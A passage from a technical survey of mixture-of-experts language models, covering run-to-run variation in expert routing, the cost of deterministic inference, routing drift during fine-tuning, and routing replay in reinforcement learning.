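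The outputs of dense models can also vary. When Verma switched Qwen3-8B from one attention kernel to another, its output changed for more than half of 256 mathematics prompts, compared with less than 1% when the kernel stayed the same.

The comparison of SGLang and Megatron gives stronger evidence. The divergence between the two programs was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model. These two models aren't closely matched either, but making both programs use the same experts reduced the larger model's divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's, and made the large differences about a tenth as common. This links most of the extra variation to routing.

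In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) made a better-matched comparison, though for training rather than text generation. Xin trained small models from scratch, including a dense model with as many active parameters as the mixture-of-experts model. Each pair of runs used the same data and starting weights but divided the work among processors differently, which changed the order of addition. Xin then measured how much the final predictions differed, on a scale where 1 is the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

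The dense runs ended 0.12 apart with 32-bit arithmetic and 0.58 apart with 16-bit arithmetic. The mixture-of-experts runs ended 0.80 apart with 32-bit arithmetic and about the same with 16-bit. The final loss was no worse in any of these runs, so the runs produced different models of equal quality.

Xin also found that as the runs began to separate, in the first 16 training steps, the routing decisions that flipped were almost exactly the near-ties. Later, as the runs' weights diverged, decisions with wide margins flipped too.

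Near-ties become more common as the number of experts grows. Xin counted a decision as a near-tie if its margin was less than 1% of the spread of the token's scores. Near-ties made up 2.7% of decisions with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64. This is roughly as expected, because eight times as many scores in the same range lie about eight times as close together. By the end of training, runs differed in 68% of routing decisions with 8 experts and in 100% with 64. But their predictions were no further apart with 64 experts than with 8, so counting changed decisions alone would exaggerate the effect on the output.

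These results suggest that routing makes models more sensitive to rounding. It is still unknown how much sensitivity routing adds when only the batch size changes. To measure that, an experimenter would need to record the experts chosen in each batch and then repeat the runs with those experts held fixed.

### What it costs to remove the variation

The most complete remedy within one serving system is to replace every kernel whose order of addition depends on the batch with a batch-invariant kernel, which always splits its sums the same way, even when another way would be faster. For attention, Thinking Machines fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. A text of 1,000 tokens is therefore always split into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, however busy the server is.

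The two main open-source serving systems, SGLang and vLLM, now offer deterministic inference for mixture-of-experts models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the launch post for SGLang's deterministic mode, listed only dense models as supported. SGLang's current guide, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a configuration for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* reports tests on DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3-30B-A3B, both gpt-oss models and several smaller mixture-of-experts models. vLLM's version is still in beta, and users have to switch it on.

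These modes are slower than the defaults. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a reproducible answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56%.

One approach with lower overhead keeps the fast kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape, padding any empty places. According to *CoRun* (2026), this works as long as a request's result at a fixed shape does not depend on its position or on the other requests. Many standard kernels already meet this condition. *BlockLock* (2026) measured the overhead of a similar method in batches of four.

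| Method | Extra time | Dense models tested |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines) | 62% | Qwen3-8B |
| SGLang's deterministic mode at launch (LMSYS) | 34% on average | Qwen3-8B |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode (*BlockLock*) | More than 100% | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B |
| Fixed batch shape in vLLM (*BlockLock*) | 5–7% | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B |

The overhead may be different for mixture-of-experts models. Fixing the batch shape may not be enough to make their outputs repeatable, because the number of tokens that reach each expert still depends on the other requests. The experts' own calculations would also need padding or batch-invariant kernels.

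Another option is to generate text with the fast kernels and check it with slower, reproducible ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that some systems save time by checking only tokens where the two best candidates have close scores, which was 8–19% of tokens in the models they tested. This catches most changed words, but routing can also change between runs at a token where one candidate scores far higher than the rest, and the check would miss that.

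Computing the router's scores with more precision is simple and takes little extra compute, but it prevents surprisingly few changes in routing decisions. When Gu and colleagues replaced a 16-bit router with a 32-bit one, the share of changed decisions fell only from 15.8% to 13.5%. A more precise router avoids exact ties and its own rounding errors, but the vector it receives already contains errors from earlier layers.

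Using higher precision throughout the model works better. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 320 changed tokens among 32,640 with bfloat16, 45 with the more precise float16 and none with 32-bit arithmetic. But 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles memory use and computation, and it makes flips rarer without ruling them out. Xin's mixture-of-experts models diverged even with 32-bit arithmetic, because training amplifies any remaining difference.

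Batch invariance also doesn't ensure that different processors produce the same output. For systems that divide experts between a CPU and a GPU, Gu and colleagues wrote a GPU kernel that repeats the CPU's additions and rounding step by step, so the output was identical wherever each expert ran. Their system was also 26% faster on average than the fastest alternative, mainly because of compressed weights and better scheduling. However, identical output is guaranteed only for the same hardware, software and batch of requests.

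Exact integer arithmetic prevents these differences because adding integers gives the same total in any order. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converts a model's weights to integers and computes every step in integers, including the router's scores. If two experts tie, their index numbers decide which one runs. Karim split GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 107 billion parameters, across three machines and got the same bits as on a single machine. Anyone with the weights could therefore repeat a run and check which experts it used.

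This method is slow and uses more memory. The integer weights of GLM-4.5-Air take up 427 GB, about twice as much as its bfloat16 weights. Even with its fastest settings, the software took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Karim does not claim that it is faster than ordinary inference.

Integer arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee batch invariance either. Karim's software scales each array of intermediate values by the largest value in it. A server that put several users' tokens in one array would create the same kind of leak that Foerster and colleagues found in 8-bit serving.

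The integer version is also a slightly different model from the floating-point original. On a test text, the two had the same most likely next token at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. The two versions could also select different experts when router scores are nearly tied, so a reproducible record of the integer model's experts may not match the experts the original would use.

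## Do routing assignments survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, can leave a token's experts almost unchanged or replace more than half of them. In one published case the fine-tuned model kept about 95% of the experts the original chose, and in another it kept 47%, although both runs used the same peak learning rate. Freezing the router does not reliably prevent this drift.

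### How training changes the scores

Write ΔW for the change in the router's weights and Δh for the change in the hidden vector that it receives. The earlier formula for a change in the scores then splits into three terms:

z′ − z = (ΔW)h + W(Δh) + (ΔW)(Δh)

The term (ΔW)h is the effect of changing the router weights while keeping the old vector, and W(Δh) is the effect of changing the vector while keeping the old weights. The product (ΔW)(Δh) is small when both changes are small. Freezing the router sets ΔW to zero, which removes (ΔW)h and (ΔW)(Δh) but leaves W(Δh).

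Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates, h = (1, 2), and the router's rows for the experts ranked eighth and ninth are (0.50, 0.90) and (0.68, 0.80). Their scores are 2.30 and 2.28, so the router selects the first of these for the last of its eight slots. Training other parts of the model while these rows stay frozen then moves the vector to (1.10, 1.95), a change of about 5% of its length. The scores become 2.305 and 2.308, and the expert that was ninth replaces the one that was eighth.

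A trainable router could have prevented this flip. Lowering the first weight in the ninth expert's row from 0.68 to 0.67 would have reduced that expert's score to 2.297. Training makes such a change only if it improves the predictions, and a frozen router's weights can't change.

The layers where routing changes depend on which weights fine-tuning updates. If it updates only the experts, the first mixture-of-experts layer receives the same vectors as before, so its frozen router sends each token of a given text to the same experts. Those experts now produce different outputs, so every later router receives different vectors and may choose different experts. If fine-tuning also updates the attention weights, routing can change even in the first layer.

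In models that add a balancing bias during selection, such as Moonlight, the choice of experts can also change while W and h stay fixed if training keeps updating that bias.

### Routing settles early in pretraining

By the time fine-tuning starts, a router's choices have usually been stable for a long time. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites several works from 2021 and 2022 that found routers' choices unstable during training. One of them, StableMoE, called the problem routing fluctuation. But later work on the OpenMoE model found that its routing stabilized early in pretraining, and *OLMoE*'s comparison of checkpoints suggested a similar pattern.

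Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked again at saved checkpoints of both models. They scored each neuron (a single unit inside an expert) by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight for that expert, and added up the neurons' scores to score each expert. They ranked the experts in each layer by score for a given kind of text and compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same.

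The median correlation between expert rankings was 0.99 for OLMoE and 0.92 for OpenMoE. Neuron rankings were less stable, at 0.94 and 0.84. These changes accumulated, so the correlation between the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.34 for OLMoE and 0.45 for OpenMoE.

Changes in routing did not fully explain the changes in the neurons. Zhou and colleagues selected steps between checkpoints where at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. On fresh text, 209 of 240 such steps in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. An expert can therefore keep its share of the tokens while different neurons inside it come to contribute most to its output, so a token routed to the same expert may no longer undergo the same computation.

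### A model that kept most of its experts

Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the highest published overlap in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an image-and-text model, on mathematics, then medical images, then satellite and aerial images, updating the router's weights throughout. At the end, the sets of eight experts the model selected had a Jaccard score of 90.1% with the original model's sets. The score was similar for mathematics (90.2%), medicine (90.1%) and remote sensing (89.9%).

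A Jaccard score of 0.901 corresponds to a top-k overlap of about 95%, so on average 7.6 of the eight selected experts stayed the same. About 45% of the sets could still have changed, if each of those had swapped exactly one expert.

The drift also grew more slowly than the number of training stages would suggest. Consecutive checkpoints had Jaccard scores of 92–94%, which correspond to overlaps of 96–97%. Three such steps would leave an overlap of 88–91% if each replaced different experts, but the final overlap was 95%. Some later changes must therefore have reversed earlier ones or altered the same assignments again, as near-ties between experts would cause.

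Zhou and colleagues also found that expert rankings changed little after pretraining in OLMoE and Instella, another open model family. The median correlation between rankings was above 0.99 across all post-training steps. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when the base model learns to imitate example answers. In that step, the correlation was 0.989 for OLMoE and 0.915 for Instella. It exceeded 0.997 for both in the later stages.

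These rankings can't show how many tokens kept the same experts, because tokens can swap experts without changing any expert's total, as in the earlier toy case.

### A model that lost half of them

Lee and colleagues compared expert selections token by token and found much more drift. They fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, on 20,000 examples of either mathematics or programming. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on about 5,000 held-out tokens from the same kind of data. With plain fine-tuning, the two models' selections overlapped by an average of 46.9% for mathematics and 48.2% for programming, so a token kept fewer than three of its six experts in a typical layer. Two random selections of six experts would overlap by 9.4% on average.

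Near-ties between the sixth and seventh experts can't fully explain drift on this scale, because swapping those two would still leave an overlap of 83%. The drift is also far larger than the effect of rounding. When Ma and colleagues compared SGLang with Megatron, about 90% of routing decisions matched exactly.

The new experts probably computed different functions from the old ones. Lo and colleagues found that experts in DeepSeekMoE, whose design is similar to Moonlight's, had close to zero similarity in their weights and, in most layers, in their outputs. Mixtral's experts were more alike, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so the same loss of overlap might matter less there.

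*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reports that plain fine-tuning substantially changes routing, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the router's probabilities before and after training. This supports the finding of drift on other models, but the divergence doesn't measure how many experts changed.

### Why the results differ so much

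The two studies that measured overlap differ in several ways at once.

| | Marsili and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 8 of 128 experts | Moonlight-16B-A3B, 6 of 64 experts |
| Training | Reinforcement learning on questions about images | Imitation of written answers in mathematics or programming |
| Share of weights trained | 22–47% per stage | All |
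| Training steps | 600 in three stages | 782 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, constant | 0.00001, falling to 0.000001 |
| Jaccard score | 0.90 | about 0.31 |
| Top-k overlap | about 95% | 47–48% |

Putting both results on the same scale widens the gap between them, since an overlap of 47% is a Jaccard score of only about 0.31. The difference in measures therefore doesn't explain the gap.

The learning rate doesn't explain the difference between the two models either. Both teams used versions of the Adam optimizer, which typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. Over the whole run, a router weight could have moved by about 0.006 in the Qwen model and 0.004 in Moonlight, yet Qwen's routing changed less.

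Averaging over tokens may explain some of the 95% overlap that Marsili and colleagues found. They compared the most probable experts "for each input and layer", where an input could be a single token or a whole question. Averaging the router's probabilities over a 400-token question before the comparison would shrink independent random changes by a factor of 20, so most near-ties between experts would no longer affect the overlap. If they averaged this way, the overlap for single tokens could be well below 95%.

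The subject of the data made little difference for Moonlight, since training on mathematics and on programming gave almost the same overlap. The source of the answers may matter more. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, so the training text stays close to what it already produces. Moonlight was instead trained to imitate answers written by another model, GLM-5.1.

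The model's starting point probably matters too. Moonlight was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The Qwen model could already follow them, since Marsili and colleagues prompted it to sort words by subject. This difference fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that most of the change after pretraining comes with the first round of supervised fine-tuning. But that round hardly changed the expert rankings in OLMoE, so its effect varies between models.

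The share of weights trained limits Δh, the change in the hidden vectors. Marsili and colleagues froze most of the experts at each stage and the image-processing part of the model throughout, so the hidden vectors had fewer ways to change than in Moonlight, where every weight was trainable.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A fair test would fine-tune separate copies of one model with each kind of training and compare the experts chosen for the same tokens. It would also have to include the kinds of text that matter to the model's users, because an average over mathematics problems doesn't measure drift on harmful requests, for example.

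### What freezing the router does

Freezing is a common precaution. Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning tool, switches off router training by default for mixture-of-experts models, according to Lee and colleagues. They didn't test a fully frozen router, but they came close with a method called Router-L2, which adds a penalty for moving the router's weights:

penalty = λ × the average over layers of ‖W′ − W‖²

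In the main runs, the penalty weight λ was 10,000. If the router matrix in every layer moved by a total distance of 0.01, the penalty would be 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is often about as large as a language model's whole prediction loss. The router could hardly move, yet the overlap with the original model was only 48.0% for mathematics and 48.6% for programming, almost the same as with plain fine-tuning.

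By the drift formula, this suggests that W(Δh) caused most of the drift in these models. The evidence is inconclusive because Lee and colleagues measured the routing of only one Router-L2 model per subject and did not report how far its weights had moved. Even a small change in W can affect routing if it aligns with the hidden vectors. But an almost frozen router was not enough to keep routing stable. Freezing the router doesn't seem necessary either, since the Qwen model kept about 95% of its experts while its router trained freely.

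Freezing can also make fine-tuning less effective. Marsili and colleagues first trained only the experts they had selected for a subject, then unfroze other parts of the model one at a time.

| Weights trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected experts only | 52.2 | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| Selected experts and router | 63.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| The same, plus attention | 65.8 | 53.1 | 52.3 |
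| The same, plus the output layer | 66.1 | 54.1 | 52.8 |

Training the router raised accuracy by 11.2 points in mathematics but only 1.3 in medicine and 0.6 in remote sensing. It also raised accuracy on subjects outside the current stage by 1.0 to 7.4 points. These figures may overstate the router's role, since attention might have provided some of the same gain if it had been added first.

These results seem to conflict with those of Router-L2, which kept the router nearly fixed and greatly improved Moonlight's accuracy. The likely explanation is that the rest of Moonlight was trainable, so changes to attention and the earlier experts could alter the hidden vectors and, through W(Δh), route tokens to different experts. Training only selected experts left far fewer ways to route more tokens to them.

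### Load balancing moves tokens away from their experts

During pretraining, many models add a load-balancing loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. He and colleagues give its usual form:

L = α Σ f_i P_i, summed over all experts

Here f_i is expert i's share of the selections divided by an even share, P_i is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the loss term. An expert that receives twice its even share has f_i = 2, so raising its probability adds twice as much to the loss as it would for an expert with an average load. Training therefore lowers the scores of busy experts relative to those of idle ones.

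Using experts evenly makes sense for a mixture of all kinds of text, where each expert can have something to process. It makes less sense for 20,000 mathematics examples, which should use the experts suited to mathematics more than the rest. On such data, Moonlight's original expert usage, averaged over layers, was far from even. At least 27% of its selections would have had to move to other experts to make usage even, compared with 7% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

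When Lee and colleagues applied the loss again during fine-tuning, the overlap with the original Moonlight was lower than with plain fine-tuning, by 5 points for mathematics and 9 points for programming.

The effect on accuracy is less consistent. In Moonlight, fine-tuning with load balancing gave slightly better scores than plain fine-tuning on the subject of the training data (31.9 against 29.4 in mathematics) and slightly worse scores on other subjects. When the researchers instead trained Moonlight on about 94,000 examples from OpenR1-Math-220k, a separately built collection, load balancing reduced the average over nine benchmarks from 40.4 to 31.2. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it lowered the average by 2.0 points after training on mathematics and by 1.1 points after training on programming. The 2.0-point drop is not much larger than the variation between runs.

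Results from He and colleagues also count against keeping the load-balancing loss during fine-tuning. Removing it raised the average score on seven sets of arithmetic and algebra problems from 65.3 to 70.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 56.4 to 59.0 for Qwen1.5-MoE. The main reason to keep the loss is speed when the experts are on different processors.

### Training only the relevant experts

Another approach is to freeze most of the experts. Expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT), a method from 2024, trains only the experts most relevant to a task. One way to measure relevance is to run sample text from the task through the model and count how often the router selects each expert. This count is divided by the number of tokens and by k, the number of experts selected per token, so that the scores in a layer add up to one. With k = 6, an expert selected for 30% of the tokens scores 0.05.

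Marsili and colleagues' method, ExpertLens, selects experts without any sample text. Each expert's row in the router matrix has the same length as a hidden vector, so the model's output layer can convert it into scores for words. ExpertLens takes each expert's ten highest-scoring words, uses a language model to identify which relate to the subject, and selects the expert if at least nine do. It selected 2,768 of the model's 6,144 experts for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing. The word labels are noisy because this language model sometimes counted fragments such as "ly" as medical terms.

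Training only the selected experts and the shared parts of the model took a quarter of the time of training the whole model and gave about the same accuracy (64.6 against 63.8 in mathematics, with smaller differences in the other two subjects). Choosing the same number of experts at random from the whole model instead lowered the mathematics score to 60.8. But random experts from outside the selected set did as well in mathematics as the selected ones, so the choice of experts matters less there than the method's logic suggests.

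He et al. compared ESFT with plain fine-tuning, DenseMixer and their own method, ExpertCondenser. DenseMixer selects experts in the usual way but also lets the unselected experts influence the router's training. ExpertCondenser reserves two places per layer for fixed experts that process every token, and gradually discourages the selection of experts that the task doesn't need. The table gives average scores after training on mathematics. The last row uses harder training examples and tests than the others.

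| Model | Plain fine-tuning | ESFT | DenseMixer | ExpertCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 56.4 | 56.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 65.3 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| OLMoE | 65.2 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.1 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.3 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 70.2 |

ESFT did about as well as plain fine-tuning on four models and worse on Qwen3. The comparison doesn't show whether ESFT keeps routing stable, because He and colleagues say its router is trained the same way as in plain fine-tuning. They also ran the competing methods themselves, which tends to favour a team's own method, although they used the same training settings throughout.

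DenseMixer also changed the router's probabilities substantially, but it beat plain fine-tuning on every model in the table. A model can therefore do well on the task even after its routing has changed a lot.

ExpertCondenser changed the router's probabilities very little, and He and colleagues conclude that it preserves the original routing structure. But the selection of experts must have changed a great deal. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token, and ExpertCondenser always gives two of those places to the same two experts. A token that would have chosen neither of them keeps at most four of its original six experts, an overlap of 67%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects four, such a token keeps at most two, an overlap of 50%. The method also adds biases that affect which experts are selected but not their weights in the mixture. He and colleagues note that these biases substantially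 change the ranking of experts, especially in later layers.

Keeping the routing probabilities stable did little to protect other abilities. After OLMoE was trained on common-sense questions, its average mathematics score fell from 17.8 to 11.9 with ExpertCondenser and to 11.3 with plain fine-tuning.

### Holding the router softly

Lee and colleagues argue for soft anchoring, which keeps the router close to its original behaviour but still lets it change. Their main method, Router Prior Bias, works in four steps.

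1. The original model processes every training example. For each layer, the method averages the router's probabilities over the tokens of the question and, separately, over the tokens of the answer.
2. It limits each average to between 0.05 and 5 times an even share. With 64 experts, an even share is 1.6%, so the limits are 0.08% and 7.8%.
3. It takes the logarithm of each value and subtracts the mean over all experts.
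4. During training, it multiplies the result by a strength β, usually 1, and adds it to the router's scores for every token in that question or answer.

With β = 1, an expert that the original model used at five times an even share gets a score 1.6 higher than one used at an even share, since ln 5 ≈ 1.6. A token can still reach a less favoured expert if its own score for that expert is high enough. After training, the method removes the bias and uses the fine-tuned router alone.

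The table shows the results for Moonlight. Each accuracy is an average over benchmarks on the training subject or on other subjects.

| Training data and method | Same subject | Other subjects | Overlap with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, plain | 29.4 | 15.7 | 46.9% |
| Mathematics, load balancing | 31.9 | 15.0 | 42.0% |
| Mathematics, Router Prior Bias | 45.8 | 19.5 | 48.5% |
| Mathematics, Router-L2 | 44.4 | 19.3 | 48.0% |
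| Programming, plain | 28.3 | 35.8 | 48.2% |
| Programming, load balancing | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.1% |
| Programming, Router Prior Bias | 41.4 | 38.7 | 48.1% |
| Programming, Router-L2 | 41.5 | 38.3 | 48.6% |

Router Prior Bias raised accuracy in mathematics by 16 points over plain fine-tuning, but it raised the overlap with the original experts by only 1.6 points. In programming, accuracy rose by 13 points while the overlap fell slightly. Even the anchored models replaced more than half of the original experts, so soft anchoring doesn't improve accuracy by keeping tokens with them.

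Lee and colleagues found a clearer difference in which experts the router tends to select together. In the anchored models, these groups matched the original model's with a score of about 0.63, compared with 0.58 or 0.59 after plain fine-tuning and 0.54 or 0.55 with load balancing. The researchers suggest that anchoring may shield experts outside a token's usual group from the new training signal, but they didn't measure this.

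The form of the anchor made little difference. Router Prior Bias, Router-L2, a penalty on changes to the router's scores and a penalty on changes to its probabilities all averaged between 27.2 and 28.3 over nine benchmarks after training on mathematics, compared with 20.3 for plain fine-tuning. Reducing the strength of Router-L2 a hundredfold changed the mathematics result by only 0.25 points.

### Why forcing the original experts failed

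Lee and colleagues tested whether enforcing the original routing completely works better than only staying near it. During training, they ignored the router's scores and always selected the experts with the highest average scores in the original model. They also shuffled the experts' identities, either within groups that the original router tended to select together or across all experts. The accuracies below are averages over nine benchmarks.

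| Control during training | Mathematics | Programming | Match of expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 20.3 | 33.3 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Soft, original experts | 28.3 | 39.6 | 0.63 |
| Soft, shuffled within groups | 27.2 | 39.0 | 0.63 |
| Forced, original experts | 24.1 | 31.5 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Forced, shuffled within groups | 18.8 | 24.9 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Forced, shuffled across all experts | 3.6 | 18.0 | 0.64–0.65 |

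Forcing the model to use its original experts gave scores 4 points lower in mathematics and 8 points lower in programming than the soft version, although the forced result comes from a single training run. Forcing still beat plain fine-tuning in mathematics. The worst-performing method had the best match of expert groups, so a high score on that measure doesn't prove that a model performs well.

Shuffling within groups replaced 46–60% of the experts that the bias favoured most, yet the soft version lost only about a point. This is further evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on each token keeping its own experts.

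The forced method was unusually strict, which limits what its failure can prove. In each layer, it used one set of experts for every token in the question and another for every token in the answer. At test time, the router chose experts for each token separately, which the experts had not been trained for. Forcing each token to use the experts that the original model had chosen for it might work better.

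### The advantage over plain fine-tuning depends on the model

The large gains on Moonlight did not carry over to Qwen3-30B-A3B. After training on mathematics, the average over nine benchmarks was 57.6 with Router Prior Bias, 57.4 with Router-L2 and 57.0 with plain fine-tuning. These differences are within the variation between runs. After training on programming, plain fine-tuning scored highest, at 64.1, compared with 63.1 for Router Prior Bias.

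The gain also shrank on Moonlight itself when the training data changed. Router Prior Bias beat plain fine-tuning by 8 points with the smaller mathematics set, but by only 1 point (41.4 to 40.4) with the 94,000 examples from OpenR1. Plain fine-tuning may have gone badly on the smaller set. It lowered Moonlight's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 26.2 to 19.5, even though the training data was mathematics.

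Part of the gap on Moonlight could also come from its balancing bias. Lee and colleagues switched off the rule that updates this bias in the runs with Router Prior Bias. They say only that plain fine-tuning used the prediction loss, so the rule may have stayed on in those runs and disturbed their routing. Qwen3 has no such bias and showed no gain, which would fit this explanation, but the small gap on OpenR1 shows that it can't be the whole explanation.

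On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Router Prior Bias beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 1.9 points across twelve benchmarks after training on mathematics, and by 1.1 after training on programming. Each result comes from a single run. Lee and colleagues say they can't yet predict from a model's properties whether anchoring will help it. Soft anchoring had a higher average than load balancing in every comparison they ran, though by only 0.2 points in programming on Qwen3.

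## Why does reinforcement learning need routing to be controlled?

Reinforcement learning compares the probabilities that two runs of a model give to the same token. If the runs send that token to different experts, the comparison mixes the effect of changing experts with the effect of learning. In several tests, training a mixture-of-experts model without correcting for this ended in collapse, a sharp fall in scores from which the model often can't recover. The main remedy is routing replay, which records the experts used in one run and forces the model to use the same ones in a later run. Researchers disagree about whether this is the best remedy.

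### How the training loop works

The model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. Each training step has four stages:

1. An inference engine such as SGLang writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker scores the answers. Under GRPO, the algorithm that most of these studies start from, each answer then gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
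3. A separate training engine such as Megatron reads the answers and computes how probable each token was under the weights that wrote it.
4. The training engine changes the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the other answers less likely.

Writing answers is slow, so trainers usually split a large batch into parts and update the weights once for each part. From the second update on, the answers come from an older version of the model. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by a ratio:

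w = new probability / old probability

GRPO also limits the ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.27. A token in a good answer stops affecting the update once its ratio passes 1.27, and a token in a bad answer stops once its ratio falls below 0.8, because the token's probability has already changed enough in the intended direction.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio between the model being trained and the model that wrote the answer into two factors:

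new (training engine) / old (inference engine) = [old (training) / old (inference)] × [new (training) / old (training)]

The first factor is the mismatch between the engines, which exists even when their weights are identical. The second is staleness, the effect of weight updates made since the model generated the answer. Routing a token to a different expert can move either factor away from 1.

Both need to stay close to 1 because the reward belongs to the whole answer. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, but token-by-token algorithms in effect replace this product with a sum:

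(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + …

If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the sum gives 1.100. If each ratio is 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the sum gives 2.00.

### What a changed expert does to an update

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it. A small update that leaves its experts unchanged might raise this to 0.51, a ratio of 1.02. If the update also changes one of the token's experts, the probability might jump to 0.65, a ratio of 1.30. If the answer was good, GRPO then ignores the token, as though the model had already learned it. A high ratio is more dangerous if the answer was bad, because GRPO then sets no upper limit on the ratio, and a token whose probability has tripled contributes three times as much to the weight update as it would if its probability had not changed.

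The update can also reach the wrong expert. Suppose the router's eighth-ranked expert helped produce a correct answer, but the ninth-ranked expert replaces it during training. An expert that doesn't run gets no direct training signal from the token, so the update adjusts the ninth expert instead of the eighth. The ratio may not reveal this. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two experts happen to produce the same output for a token, they also produce the same probabilities, so the ratio stays the same even though the training signal goes to a different expert.

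An earlier paper from the Alibaba team that split the ratio, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), calls these changes expert-activation volatility. It reports that about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base activates for a given answer change after each update. If the 10% refers to individual expert picks, about 38 of a token's 384 picks would change. That would be much larger than the difference between SGLang and Megatron at identical weights. About 10% of routing decisions differed there, but a decision counts as different even if only one of its eight experts changes.

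*PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found less change in the same model. At the end of a GRPO run with two updates per batch, 23% of routing decisions differed from the recorded ones, mostly by one expert, so at least 3% of the individual expert picks had changed.

### Averaging the ratio over a whole answer

Zheng and colleagues proposed a new algorithm, GSPO, that gives every token in an answer the same ratio. For an answer of T tokens, it is the geometric mean of the separate ratios:

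s = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)

If one token's probability halves in an answer of 10,000 tokens, s falls only to 0.99993, which is within GSPO's much narrower limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. Increases and decreases in token probabilities also partly cancel out. The argument for GSPO is that a model remains a competent language model when some of its experts change, so the probability of a whole answer shouldn't change much even if the probabilities of single tokens do.

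In the team's own test, GRPO needed routing replay to train properly. GSPO trained stably without it and did better on mathematics and programming. The paper concludes that GSPO removes the need for replay, which adds memory and communication overhead and may limit how fully the model uses its experts. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

Later tests only partly support the claim. When Ma and colleagues made eight updates per batch, GRPO collapsed and GSPO did not. But when they fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on long reasoning examples and then trained it with four updates per batch, GSPO collapsed at step 90. The original GSPO test used the same base model, limits and number of updates per batch, so the difference may come from the fine-tuning data or the learning rate.

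Averaging also doesn't stop the training signal from reaching the wrong expert. GSPO changes how much an answer counts, but the training engine's routing still determines which experts are updated on it.

### Two forms of replay

A model processes each answer at least three times: when the inference engine generates it, when the training engine recomputes its probabilities under the old weights, and when the training engine updates the weights. The two forms of replay record the selected experts during different passes.

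| | Records the experts when | Forces them when | Reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (vanilla routing replay) | Recomputing old probabilities | Updating the weights | Staleness |
| R3 (rollout routing replay) | Writing the answer | Recomputing and updating | Engine mismatch and staleness |

With only one update per batch, R2 has no effect because the weights haven't changed since the recomputation, but R3 still does because the two engines can choose different experts even with identical weights.

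Replay fixes which experts run but recalculates their weights in the mixture. It applies the usual softmax rule to the router's current scores z′, but over the recorded set S:

g_i = exp(z′_i) / Σ exp(z′_j), summed over the experts j in S

Suppose a layer selects two experts and the recorded pair is A and B. Their current scores are 1.0 and 0.4, while expert C scores 0.5. Ordinary routing would now choose A and C. Replay keeps A and B and gives them weights of 0.65 and 0.35. The scores of A and B still affect the output, so the router still learns from them, but it learns nothing about C from this token.

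Routing replay doesn't tie a model to its original routing. The system records a new selection of experts for every batch, so the selection can change a lot over hundreds of steps, even if each update uses the recorded experts. The finished model also routes tokens without replay.

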